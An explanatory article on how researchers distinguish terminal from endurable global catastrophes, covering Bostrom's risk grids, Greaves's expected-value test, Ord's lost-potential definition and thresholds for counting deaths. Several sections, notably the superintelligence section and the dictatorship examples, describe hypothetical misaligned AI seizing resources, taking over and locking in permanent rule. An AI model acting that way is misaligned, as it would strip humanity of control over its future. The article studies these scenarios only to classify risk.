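# Terminal and endurable global catastrophes, and how the distinction applies to superintelligence

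## What separates a terminal global catastrophe from an endurable one

A global catastrophe is an event that seriously damages human well-being across the world. Researchers call it endurable if humanity can recover from it or at least cope with its effects, and terminal if it kills everyone or permanently destroys most of what humanity could have become. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used these terms in a 2002 paper that sorted dangers by how many people they threaten and how badly.

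In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) classes a Nazi-style Reich that lasts for a decade as endurable because humanity could eventually recover, even though it would be extremely horrible. He also describes a fundamentalist movement that comes to dominate the world and whose government uses advanced surveillance or mind control to make revolt impossible. If that government lasts forever, it permanently stops humanity's development, so Bostrom classes the case as terminal. The fundamentalists might well kill fewer people than the Reich, but the catastrophe is terminal because humanity could never escape their rule.

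### Scope, intensity and probability

Bostrom describes the size of a risk along three dimensions. Scope is the size of the group at risk. Intensity is how badly each person in the group would fare. Probability is the best current estimate of how likely the bad outcome is. Leaving probability aside, Bostrom combines three levels of scope with two of intensity to get six kinds of risk. He gives an example of each except the global terminal kind, which he marks only with an X.

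| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of a car | Fatal car crash |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | X (existential risk) |

"Global" here means the whole of humankind and whatever succeeds it. "Local", the middle row, covers any group between one person and everyone, such as a city, a nation or an ethnic group. A national recession does far more harm than the theft of a car, but both belong in the endurable column because the victims carry on afterwards. Bostrom later revised the scale of scope. In the 2008 version, as Torres (2015) describes it in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an existential risk is still terminal in intensity but "transgenerational" in scope, meaning that it affects all future generations as well as the living.

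Each cell of the grid can also be given a probability. Other things equal, Bostrom considers a risk more serious if its probability is substantial and people can change how likely it is. The probability is subjective and depends on what people know at the time. Before the first atomic bomb test, for instance, some people worried that the explosion might start a chain reaction and ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as the first existential risk that humans created, because people then could not be sure. Bostrom's subjective opinion was that it would be misguided to put the combined probability of all existential disasters below 25 per cent.

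A terminal risk is the possibility of a terminal catastrophe, so the risk can exist even if the catastrophe never happens. Writers often confuse the two. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes a model of pandemics in which each outbreak has "only a one in ten thousand chance of causing an existential risk". Read literally, this means that only one outbreak in ten thousand carries any danger of extinction, which is implausible because any global pandemic carries at least a little. The modellers presumably meant that one in ten thousand would cause extinction.

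### What counts as terminal

Bostrom calls an outcome terminal if its victims are "either annihilated or irreversibly crippled", in ways that radically reduce their chance of living the sort of life they aspire to. This includes outcomes that people survive. Bostrom's examples for a single person are death, permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence. The prisoner may live for another fifty years in fair health, but the life that he or she had hoped for is over. For a people, genocide is terminal (Bostrom mentions the annihilation of several Indian nations), and so is permanent enslavement, though the people are still alive.

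The same idea, applied to humanity as a whole, gives Bostrom's definition of an existential risk: one where an adverse outcome would annihilate intelligent life that originated on Earth "or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The curtailment must be both permanent and drastic. The ten-year Reich doesn't qualify because it is drastic but temporary. Losing a species of frog is permanent, but it leaves humanity's prospects much as they were, and Bostrom classes threats to biodiversity as endurable. Philosophers disagree about how to measure "potential" and how much of it must be lost. Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* surveys several rival definitions, some based on lost potential and others on lost expected value (the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability).

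A global catastrophe is endurable if humanity can either recover from it or adapt to it. Humanity may recover from a world war fought with conventional weapons or from a major global recession. Moderate global warming, another of Bostrom's examples, probably fits the second case better, since humanity may never return to its earlier state but find ways to live with the change. Bostrom also counts a global dark age as endurable, provided that it ends. The paper explicitly says that being endurable does not make a catastrophe acceptable or minor.

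Neither category is defined by a number of deaths, so a catastrophe that killed billions of people could still be endurable if the survivors rebuilt. Bostrom thought it possible that some people would survive even an all-out nuclear war between the United States and Russia. Whether such a war was terminal would then depend on what happened to the survivors and their descendants, which no one could determine from the first year's death toll. In Bostrom's view, a smaller nuclear war, such as one between India and Pakistan, is not an existential risk, though it could easily be among the worst things that have ever happened.

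A catastrophe could also be terminal without anyone dying or even noticing a disaster. Convergence Analysis takes several examples from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). In one, humanity irrevocably gives up further technological progress. Life goes on much as before, and no one suffers any sudden harm. Ord compares this to parents choosing not to educate their child; the child is not in pain but loses a great many possible futures. In another example, the world permanently adopts a single fundamentalist religion, and much of the population may welcome it.

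Ord's example about technology treats freezing humanity's present state as a catastrophe if humanity's potential greatly exceeds that state. This stretches the ordinary meaning of "catastrophe" a long way, and a reader who thinks life in the early twenty-first century is about as good as life gets will see no great loss in such a freeze. Extinction needs much less argument to count as a catastrophe. This is one reason why the cases without deaths are more disputed than those in which everyone dies, and why it helps to keep extinction separate from the other terminal outcomes, even though the grid puts them all in a single cell.

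### Terminal for whom

Whether a catastrophe is terminal depends on whose prospects are being considered, so the same event can belong in two cells at once. Genocide is terminal for the people it destroys but endurable for humanity. Bostrom makes the same point about the decade-long Reich, which would be terminal for many individuals and for the ethnic groups it persecuted, and about the war between India and Pakistan, which could be terminal for the cities under attack.

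The distinction can sound callous unless readers understand that it does not rank catastrophes by how much suffering they cause. Bostrom writes of the two world wars, smallpox and the Black Death that from the perspective of humankind as a whole even the worst of them are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". This is defensible as a claim about the survival of the species, but it would be grotesque as a claim about suffering, and the same passage acknowledges how tragic such events are for the people immediately affected. A comfortable but permanent stagnation could be terminal while causing far less misery than a famine from which the world recovers.

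The global terminal cell has its own name largely because of the value of the future that a terminal catastrophe would take away. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* also gives a practical reason, which does not depend on any view about future generations. People have learned to handle fires, epidemics and industrial accidents largely by trial and error, limiting the damage each time and doing better the next. A terminal catastrophe would leave no chance to learn from it, so precautions have to come before the first instance and rely on foresight alone. Institutions that grew up around survivable disasters may be poor at this. Bostrom adds that reducing such a risk benefits everyone, whoever pays for it, so markets will probably supply too little risk reduction.

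### "Existential" and "global catastrophic"

Most writers today use neither of Bostrom's adjectives. They usually call the global terminal class "existential risk", and its companion term is "global catastrophic risk". Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, trace the first term to Bostrom's 2002 paper and the spread of the second to a volume of essays he co-edited in 2008. They searched a bibliographic database for the two phrases and found 3,437 documents containing at least one of them. They removed many of these because "existential risk" is also used in unrelated senses, such as in writing about one person's illness. They also note that definitions vary even among specialists.

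The main disagreement about the term "global catastrophic risk" is whether it includes terminal catastrophes. The 2008 volume used it loosely for any risk that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale, which includes extinction and makes existential risks a subset. *Four Global Catastrophic Risks*, an article that gives COVID-19 as a good example of the relevant scale, also treats existential risks as a subset. Other writers reserve the term for disasters that are not terminal, so "catastrophic" and "existential" name separate, adjacent classes. Proposed minimum death tolls for the less severe class also differ by orders of magnitude.

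The meaning of "existential" also varies. Title 6 of the U.S. Code, *Domestic Security*, which incorporates a 2022 law, defines an existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction" and a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". RAND (2024), which the government commissioned under that law, draws the same distinction. Bostrom's unending fundamentalist government would be an existential catastrophe under the 2002 definition, but under the American statute it could only be a global catastrophic one, in the same class as a pandemic from which the world recovers in ten years. The same is true if people survive the collapse of civilisation but their descendants never rebuild it.

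The term "existential catastrophe" is also sometimes applied too broadly. Jehn and colleagues list a "long-lasting global dictatorship" among the common examples, but a long-lasting dictatorship isn't necessarily terminal by Bostrom's test. One that fell after three centuries and left humanity free to resume its development would be endurable, like the ten-year Reich, though it would do much more harm.

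Global catastrophes can be divided into endurable and terminal ones. "Existential catastrophe", in Bostrom's sense, is another name for a terminal catastrophe. Extinction is one of several kinds of terminal catastrophe.

### The question about superintelligence

Four terms are needed to place artificial intelligence on this grid. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual task. A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend; it need not be hostile or superintelligent. Resource seizure occurs when an AI takes computing power, money, energy, matter or territory without the consent of those who hold it. An AI takeover occurs when misaligned AI systems gain effectively all power over human affairs. A seizure can be as small as the unauthorised use of a few computers, so most conceivable seizures fall far short of a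 takeover.

Bostrom's 2002 list includes superintelligence more than once. In the best-known example, its makers ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it causes human extinction by seizing all the matter in the solar system to build a giant calculating device. Under a separate heading, a badly programmed superintelligence takes over and carries out the faulty goals it was given. Some form of advanced civilisation continues, but it realises only a narrow part of what would have been possible and desirable. In a third entry, a small group of people control the first superintelligence and use it to impose their own values on the world. This AI does what its owners want, so it is not misaligned and the result is not an AI takeover, though it may be just as permanent.

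All of these are terminal. The paper has no example of an endurable disaster from superintelligence, though its grid allows for one. An AI that stole a company's money would do familiar, local damage. One that disrupted the world economy for a year might cause something like a global recession. Even a complete takeover would belong in the same cell as the decade-long Reich if people reversed it after ten years. If they lived on but never regained any real say over the future, which researchers call permanent disempowerment, their position would be closer to that of Bostrom's prisoner serving a life sentence.

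Whether a superintelligence's seizure of resources would be terminal or endurable depends on how much it could take before people lost the means to recover or cope, and on whether anything would make it stop before then.

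## How "terminal" is defined: extinction, lost value or lost potential

Whether a catastrophe is terminal depends on what humanity has to lose and how much of it. Bostrom's 2002 definition leaves room for several answers, and Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, has tested the main ones against imagined cases. The resulting definitions often agree, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) point out in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*. For example, an asteroid that wiped out all intelligent life would be terminal under any of them. They disagree about harder cases, such as a world dictatorship that people have a small chance of overthrowing. An AI takeover that people might one day reverse raises the same difficulty.

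### Extinction

The simplest definition equates a terminal catastrophe with the extinction of the human species. Greaves finds two faults in it. First, it counts extinction at any time as a catastrophe, when only early extinction would be one. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run out of usable energy, and it would not be a catastrophe if people lasted as long as physics allows. Second, the definition puts too much weight on biology. If *Homo sapiens* slowly evolved into a different species, there would be no humans left in the strict sense, but nothing need have gone wrong. Greaves thinks the same could be true if another kind of being, even an artificial one, took humanity's place, provided it had the intelligence and capacity for feeling that make humans special.

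Greaves therefore changes the definition to "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". "Earth-originating" replaces "on Earth" because it wouldn't matter if the Earth became uninhabitable while our descendants flourished on other planets. Nor would a thriving alien civilisation in another galaxy make the extinction of Earth-originating life any less of a loss. Greaves also adds "sentient", since Bostrom's wording mentions only intelligent life. A world of intelligent machines that felt nothing might count as survival under Bostrom's definition, but not under Greaves's.

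A new intelligent species might also evolve on Earth after humans had died out, but Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, does not rely on this to make up for the loss of humanity. The planet may stay habitable for another billion years or so, but a second intelligent species is far from certain to evolve, and less likely still if the disaster also killed the great apes. It would also not necessarily have the qualities that people value. Bostrom counts every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, even one that some theories of value would rate as fairly benign.

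Even the improved extinction definition is too narrow, because it leaves out permanent world dictatorship and a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Greaves adds a third case, in which extreme climate change permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support without hastening extinction.

Counting only extinction as terminal can also put the catastrophe at the wrong moment. Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine a regime that uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. It rules for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture for decades and everyone starves. By the extinction definition, the eruption is the terminal event. But humanity had already lost nearly everything when the regime took hold, and sooner or later something would have killed everyone.

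### The value an event actually destroys

To include such cases, Greaves counts any event that is about as bad as extinction, or worse. On one version of this definition, an event is terminal if it actually causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. That value is whatever would be lost if everyone died painlessly today. It does not include happiness that would exist with or without humanity, such as that of aliens nobody has met.

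This definition covers the dictatorship and the ruined planet. The drawback is that nobody can be sure at the time whether it applies. If a regime uses AI to take over the world and looks certain to last for ever, but falls ten years later, then by this definition the takeover was never terminal, even though every sensible observer would have called it terminal. People could still try to prevent such takeovers, because the risk depends only on how likely they are to destroy most of the future's value.

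If any event that causes the loss of most of humanity's future is a terminal catastrophe, then even helping somebody across the road could be one. In Greaves's example, the delay slightly changes who meets whom and which children are born. A century later, one of the people who would not otherwise have existed sets up a permanent tyranny, and most of humanity's future is lost.

Greaves rejects the reply that a catastrophe should include only the harm within the event itself. On that view, the Boxing Day tsunami was a catastrophe because the deaths were part of it, whereas the helpful stranger only set a catastrophe in motion. But this would also rule out the standard examples, such as a permanent dictatorship, where most of the value is lost in the centuries after the takeover. A better reply is to count only losses that follow reasonably predictably, but once predictability matters, it is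 more natural to work with probabilities from the start. Greaves still regards the definition based on actual value as a reasonable alternative, and thinks that calling the good deed a catastrophe may be odd but does no practical harm, since nobody could have foreseen the result.

### Expected value and the escape hatch

Cotton-Barratt and Ord had already proposed a definition based on probabilities: an existential catastrophe is an event that "causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value". "Value" here means whatever people care about and want in the world. Greaves turns this into a test, which in slightly simplified notation is:

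E[V] − E[V if C] > α × (E[V] − E[V if X])

V is the value of the future and E[V] is its expected value. C is the event in question, X is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, and α is a fraction below one. The left side is the expected value that the event would destroy, and the bracket on the right is the expected value that extinction would destroy. An event is terminal if its loss is more than α times the loss from extinction. Greaves suggests 90 per cent for α but says that 50 per cent would also be reasonable. Any exact figure is somewhat arbitrary, which Greaves considers appropriate because the concept is vague.

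The test assumes that extinction would be an enormous loss. Some people disagree, perhaps because they think that only harm to people who will exist anyway matters, or that the harm humans do to animals outweighs the value of human lives. If the future has negative value, the right side of the inequality falls below zero, and even an event that changes nothing counts as terminal. Anyone with such a view needs a different benchmark, and Greaves leaves open what it should be.

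Greaves's main example is a "dictatorship with narrow escape hatch". A totalitarian government takes over the world, and its structure and technology make it very likely to last until humanity dies out, but people have about a 1 per cent chance of overthrowing it. To illustrate the test with invented numbers, suppose the future is worth 100 before the takeover, 0 after extinction and 5 under permanent dictatorship, and that a successful revolt would restore the full 100. The expected value after the takeover is then 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95. The table gives the same calculation for higher chances of escape.

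| Chance of escape | Expected value after takeover | Share lost | If α is 50% | If α is 90% | Best future still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.95 | 94% | Terminal | Terminal | 100 |
| 30% | 33.5 | 66.5% | Terminal | Endurable | 100 |
| 60% | 62 | 38% | Endurable | Endurable | 100 |

With these values, the takeover is terminal on the stricter 90 per cent standard only if the chance of escape is below about 5 per cent. On the 50 per cent standard, it is terminal if that chance is below about 47 per cent. A real takeover could easily fall between those figures, and two people who agreed on every fact and value could then classify it differently because they used different standards.

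Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that if a takeover leaves a slight hope of escape and that hope later disappears, humanity has suffered two existential catastrophes, because it loses most of its expected value at the takeover and then most of what remained. The second loss isn't always that large. In the 1 per cent case, the end of hope reduces the expected value from 5.95 to 5, only 16 per cent of what was left, because most of the remaining value lay in life under the regime. In the 30 per cent case, it falls from 33.5 to 5, a loss of 85 per cent. If α is 90 per cent, neither the takeover nor the end of hope is terminal by itself here, though together they destroy 95 per cent of the original value. A strict threshold can therefore miss a disaster that happens in stages, unless one treats the stages as a single event.

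The result also depends on how good the future looked beforehand. Suppose people already thought there was a 95 per cent chance of permanent dictatorship, which puts the expected value at 9.75. When the dictatorship arrives, the expected value falls to 5, a loss of about 49 per cent, so the event is not terminal on either standard. Greaves points out more generally that, under this kind of definition, a bad outcome that is already close to certain does not count as a catastrophe when it comes. If everybody knows that the catastrophe has already happened, assuming that it happened does not change the expected value at all. Greaves proposes judging an event by the evidence that people had before it occurred or became settled.

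### Lost potential

Most of the literature defines terminal catastrophes by lost potential instead. Bostrom's 2012 definition largely repeats his 2002 version, but specifies that the extinction must be premature and that the lost potential is "for desirable future development". Ord's shorter definition is "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". It does not mention extinction separately, since an extinct humanity has no potential left. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) explains that "losing our potential means getting locked into a bad set of futures". These include a world without humans, one without civilisation and one whose civilisation is stuck in a terrible form.

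All of this depends on what "potential" means. It might mean the value of the best future that is still possible. On this reading, the final column of the table shows no loss in any of the three dictatorships, because people might overthrow the regime and then achieve everything they could have achieved before. A 1 per cent chance of escape counts as much as a 60 per cent chance. Greaves adds that hardly anything becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle put every atom of humanity back in place, so humanity would still have its potential in this sense.

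Potential might instead mean how well things would go if humanity acted as wisely as possible from now on. Greaves objects that many of the worst scenarios are bad because nobody expects humanity to act wisely in them. A population under a permanent dictatorship cannot follow the best possible policy, and assuming that it will removes the problem by definition.

Ord seems to accept that humanity's potential can be destroyed even if some possibility of a good future remains. In passages that Convergence Analysis quotes, Ord includes cases where there is still "some remote chance of recovery", provided that "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains". Ord deliberately leaves vague both the threshold and how a set of possible futures determines humanity's potential. Convergence Analysis would prefer the definition to specify "the vast majority" of that potential. The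 1 per cent dictatorship is clearly terminal on either wording and the 60 per cent one clearly isn't, but reaching these answers requires weighing futures by their probability. Greaves concludes that potential, properly understood, is expected value, and that the latter term would be less confusing.

### Catastrophes that people cannot recognise

In another of Greaves's cases, "secret lock-in", a dictatorship takes over the world and life becomes grim for most people. A resistance movement forms and hopes to overthrow the regime within its members' lifetimes. But the regime has powerful AI technology that makes its rule permanent, and only the dictators' inner circle knows this. Everyone else may rationally go on hoping for the rest of human history.

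Suppose the public now finds out. If people had put the chance of escape at 30 per cent, their estimate of the future's value falls from 33.5 to 5 on the earlier numbers. On a simple reading of the test, the discovery is terminal if α is 50 per cent. This seems wrong, because the disaster happened when the regime took over and people only learned about it later.

The mistake comes from reading "if C" in the formula as assuming that C is true and revising every belief accordingly, which philosophers call conditioning. Convincing evidence of a lock-in makes a lock-in much more likely, so the expected value falls sharply. Greaves prefers another method, counterfactual imaging, which changes only what C would cause. If the public found such evidence, the regime would be exactly as strong as before. The evidence would be accurate in the possible worlds where the regime is permanent and misleading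 in the others. The chance of escape therefore stays at 30 per cent and the expected value at 33.5. The discovery is not a catastrophe under this method, but the takeover still is, because it causes the loss.

Defining a catastrophe as an event after which people lower their estimates of the future would not help. In a secret lock-in, the public might never lower its estimates as far as it should. After extinction, nobody would be left to revise an estimate, so the definition would exclude the clearest example of a terminal catastrophe.

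Another solution is to use objective chances in place of anyone's evidence, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord do. The chance of escape then drops when the regime secures its rule, whether or not anybody notices. Greaves takes this option seriously. President Kennedy put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". That seems a meaningful claim about the world even if physics had already fixed the outcome. But such chances depend on the level at which one describes the world, and it isn't obvious whether psychology, politics or some other level is the right one. Greaves leans towards evidence combined with imaging, though without much confidence.

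On either account, people may live through a terminal event without being able to tell it from an endurable one. The resistance in Greaves's example has the same evidence it would have if the regime were going to fall in twenty years. The classification also depends on how people describe the event. "A dictatorship takes over" might be endurable on the public's evidence, while "a dictatorship takes over and can never fall" is terminal on anyone's. Only the inner circle knows that the second description is true, so anyone else judging the takeover as it happens has to guess whether it will last, and may never find out if they guessed wrong.

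### Why permanence may need to be a condition

The expected-value test does not require the loss to be permanent. Greaves shows why this might matter with an admittedly unrealistic case. A powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people in the twenty-first century, more than the total expected to live after 2200, and tortures them throughout their lives. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and from 2200 onwards everything returns to normal. If there are enough victims, the suffering destroys as much expected value as extinction would, so the catastrophe is terminal under this test even though humanity recovers completely.

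Greaves's preferred definition therefore requires "the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity". A loss is permanent if, at every later date, the future from that date on is worth much less than it would have been. The sadist's crime fails this condition because the future after 2200 is as good as ever. A dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of falling meets it, even though the dictatorship is not certain to last, because it lowers the expected value of every later period.

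If humanity does escape, despite having only a 1 per cent chance, it has recovered from a terminal catastrophe, which sounds like a contradiction. Cotton-Barratt and Ord noticed that Bostrom's definition handles this case awkwardly. Denying that the takeover was an existential catastrophe seems wrong, since people had every reason to try to prevent it, but it is odd to say that they permanently lost a potential they later regained. Their solution is to count the takeover as terminal, given the prospects at the time, and to treat the extraordinarily lucky escape as a second event, an "existential eucatastrophe", meaning one that greatly increases expected value.

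A loss can also be permanent but too small to be terminal. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives an example in which governments can remove a 1 per cent risk that bioterrorists will kill everyone this century, but only by forming a world government that makes civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at all future times. A future worth 100 without either problem has an expected value of 99 if they refuse and 95 if they agree. The 5 per cent loss is permanent and worse than the extinction risk, but it falls far short of either of Greaves's values for α.

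Bostrom has conceded that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures are either very good or very bad, and less useful if their value varies continuously. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that it does vary continuously, partly because groups with different values may divide up the resources of space. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post connected with the paper, replied that most lock-ins with predictable long-term effects would leave the world less than 10 per cent as good as it could have been, and would therefore be existential catastrophes themselves. This disagreement is about what the future is likely to contain, so a definition can't settle it. If the commenter is right, the choice of α between 50 and 90 per cent hardly matters, because few real cases will fall in that range.

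### Whose values

All the definitions except extinction depend on a judgement about what makes a future good. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that in practice this judgement comes from one moral outlook, which they call the techno-utopian approach. It combines the hope that technology will carry people beyond their biological limits, the view that one should maximise total well-being, and the belief that effects on the distant future matter most. They doubt that many people hold all three views. They cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family of moral theories that includes the second view.

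Cremer and Kemp's clearest target is Bostrom, who classifies existential catastrophes by whether humanity reaches "technological maturity", a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible. By this standard, a humanity that lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without much new technology would have suffered an existential catastrophe, as it would have if a nuclear war had killed everyone. Cremer and Kemp expect many people to find it absurd to class the two together.

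Cremer and Kemp think vaguer terms such as "potential" only hide the problem. Ord wants humanity to make itself safe first and then reflect at length on which future would be best. But they argue that people cannot know their potential is safe until they know what it consists of. Getting to safety also involves choices between values, since slowing technological progress may look like a danger to one person and a precaution to another. Ord's definition also does not settle how much potential must be lost, or how likely the loss must be to last, so two analysts could not be expected to reach the same result.

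Ord has a partial answer. In a 2019 talk, he gave five reasons to protect humanity from such catastrophes: the harm to people alive at the time, the loss of the future, the debt to past generations, the recklessness that such a failure would show, and the possibility that there is no other intelligent life in the universe. People who reject utilitarianism can accept several of these. But they explain why humanity's potential is worth preserving, not which futures would count as losing it. They work best for extinction, where Cremer and Kemp agree that many moral theories converge.

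Cremer and Kemp would divide the subject into four questions. Two are mainly scientific: what causes global catastrophes, and what could cause human extinction. The other two are mainly philosophical: whether extinction would be good or bad, and which forms of society are good or bad. Researchers could then estimate the probability of extinction without first agreeing about utopia. The division would also help prevent a common error, in which journalists report Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe as a chance of extinction. To decide which societies to avoid, Cremer and Kemp suggest starting with dystopias that most theories of value would reject.

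Greaves is not persuaded that a definition free of value judgements would be better. People discuss these events because they would be so bad, and the only existing definition that avoids value judgements entirely is premature extinction, which leaves out too much. Scientists who dislike moral language can use the moral concept to pick out events worth studying, such as an AI lock-in, and then study them in neutral terms. A neutral definition also wouldn't end moral disagreement. People now agree that the events are terrible but disagree about which ones qualify. Under a neutral definition they would agree on which events qualify but disagree about how bad they are, and Greaves sees no clear advantage either way.

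The objection is stronger against Bostrom's technological maturity than against Greaves's test, which works with any account of value. Someone who prizes a stable and equal society might value the billion years without new technology at 90 out of 100, which makes the loss endurable, while someone who thinks nearly all value lies in settling the galaxy might value them at 1, which makes the loss terminal. But nobody can apply the test without choosing a value, so Cremer and Kemp are right that the choice should be explicit.

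The two approaches can be combined. Greaves accepts that one may narrow a definition by describing the outcomes that seem most important. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) keeps a broad definition based on potential but gives separate probabilities for extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, so a reader who cares only about extinction can use that figure alone. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, who prefer the definition based on expected value, also recommend the plainer term "extinction risk" wherever it is sufficient.

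## Scales and thresholds used to classify global risks

Most people who study real risks use methods less exact than Greaves's test. They sort outcomes into classes, count deaths or assign colours. Laws and company policies set their own thresholds. These schemes measure different things, so an event that is catastrophic under one may fall outside another.

### Bostrom's classes of terminal catastrophe

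In 2002, Bostrom divided terminal catastrophes into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. Three of the four definitions refer to "posthumanity", a later stage of civilisation in which technology has given people abilities far beyond those of present humans. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he replaced them with four classes that refer to technological maturity instead. The old and new classes correspond only roughly.

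| 2002 class | What happens | 2013 class | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bang | A fairly sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate, ends intelligent life from Earth | Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity |
| Crunch | People live on but never reach posthumanity | Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity |
| Shriek | Posthumanity arrives but achieves only a narrow part of what is possible and desirable | Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity in a way that is dismally and permanently flawed |
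| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses almost everything we value | Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them |

The classes describe outcomes, so one cause can appear in several of them. Bostrom lists bangs roughly from the most to the least likely cause of extinction, and badly programmed superintelligence is fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that our world is a computer simulation that someone switches off. Superintelligence also appears among the shrieks. An AI that turns the solar system into a calculating device causes a bang, while one that takes over and carries out faulty goals causes a shriek. The same programming mistake could lead to either, depending on what the faulty goals allowed.

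Bostrom also puts world governments in two classes. One that permanently stops technological progress is a crunch, while one that allows progress but wastes most of what it makes possible is a shriek. He classifies control of the first superintelligence by a small group of people as a shriek. Estimating the total risk from superintelligence therefore requires adding up entries from different classes. He thought crunches much less likely than bangs, and gave shrieks a substantial probability.

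The 2002 classes had no obvious place for a humanity that dwindled over several centuries and then died out, because a bang has to be fairly sudden. The 2013 classes count this as extinction, but they still overlap for AI. Bostrom's flawed realisations include a technologically mature civilisation of machines that have no conscious experience. If an AI killed everyone and built such a civilisation, the result would be extinction if "humanity" means human beings, and a flawed realisation if it includes whatever intelligence succeeds them.

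### The 2013 grid and Torres's objections

Bostrom's 2013 paper also enlarged the original grid of scope and intensity. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of an AI safety textbook, reproduces the later version. The enlarged grid has five levels of scope: personal, local, global, trans-generational (affecting many generations) and pan-generational (affecting all or almost all future generations). It has three levels of severity: imperceptible, endurable and crushing. A crushing risk causes death or a permanent and drastic fall in the quality of life. Existential risks occupy the single cell that is both pan-generational and crushing.

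The 2013 grid changes the meaning of "endurable". The ten-year Reich was endurable in 2002, but in the 2013 grid a short-lived global tyranny is crushing in severity and only global in scope. The classification changed because duration now counts toward scope instead of severity, not because Bostrom had become more pessimistic about tyrannies. Severity now describes how badly the affected people fare, and scope describes, among other things, how many generations are affected. "Endurable" in the 2002 sense covers both the endurable and the crushing cells of the 2013 grid's "global" row.

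Torres had noticed that the 2008 version of the grid, which had four levels of scope, conflated time with severity. In an essay on defining existential risk, Torres also objects that the grid does not match the definition. The top right cell of the 2008 grid gives human extinction as its example, but the definition is about intelligent life that originated on Earth. Torres imagines that the first mind copied into a computer belongs to a religious extremist. Its copies become superintelligent, kill every human, settle the cosmos and flourish. Intelligent life from Earth survives and may even fulfil its potential, so under the definition no existential catastrophe has occurred. But the grid puts the event in the worst cell, as nearly everyone would.

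Torres also objects to the axes. A harmful mutation that passes from one person to all of their descendants is personal in space and transgenerational in time, but people using the 2008 grid have to choose one label. The bombing of Hiroshima and the storm that hit New York in 2012 were both local, but only the bombing had effects that lasted for generations. On the other axis, "terminal" covers some events that people survive, so it isn't really the opposite of "endurable". Torres also objects to listing "imperceptible" separately, because it is just a very mild form of endurable.

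*A New Typology of Risks* (Torres, 2015) addresses these problems by separating how widely an event reaches at one time, how long its effects last, and whether those affected survive. It uses "terminal" in the dictionary sense, in which people are either dead or alive, and treats "endurable" as a matter of degree. Ageing, which was hard to place in the earlier grids, is global and terminal but only generational, since it kills every individual without ending the population. An engineered pandemic that killed everyone would be global, terminal and transgenerational.

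In Torres's typology, a permanent world dictatorship is global, transgenerational and endurable. Torres still counts it as existential if it is bad enough, because humanity could not recover from it or learn from it. The typology is clearer about time than Bostrom's definition, but it has no rule for how bad a permanent, survivable event must be to count as existential. Torres has to judge this, just as Bostrom's word "drastically" required a judgement. The typology also reverses the 2002 usage, in which a permanent dictatorship is terminal.

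### How many deaths make a global catastrophe

None of these grids contains a number. The best-known numbers come from the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković. On its website for the book, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research group that Bostrom directed, gives two examples. An earthquake that killed 10,000 people or did $10 billion of damage would be too small to count as a global catastrophe. An influenza pandemic that killed 10 million people or cost $10 trillion would count, even if it spared some region of the world entirely. The editors deliberately set no cut-off between these figures, which differ by a factor of a thousand, so the book leaves open whether a disaster that killed one million people would qualify. The figure of 10 million deaths is only an example of a disaster that clearly qualifies, though people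 sometimes quote it as the minimum.

Work on AI uses a wide range of thresholds for catastrophe. At the lower end, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as the risk of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order, and treats existential risk as a subset. A much higher threshold, the death of 10 per cent of humanity, has become common. With a world population of about 8.2 billion, that is 820 million people, or 82 times the 10 million deaths that the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks* gives as a clear example of a global catastrophe.

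In *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a briefing for the United Nations disaster risk office, Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) use the 10 per cent figure to set global catastrophes apart from anything in living experience, though they call the figure arbitrary. They estimate that COVID-19 killed between 6 and 20 million people, and say that a global catastrophe would have to be at least a hundred times larger. COVID-19 therefore meets the 2008 standard if it killed more than 10 million people, but falls far short of the 10 per cent standard. Some researchers would set the minimum at 25 per cent and also require severe disruption of critical systems such as food.

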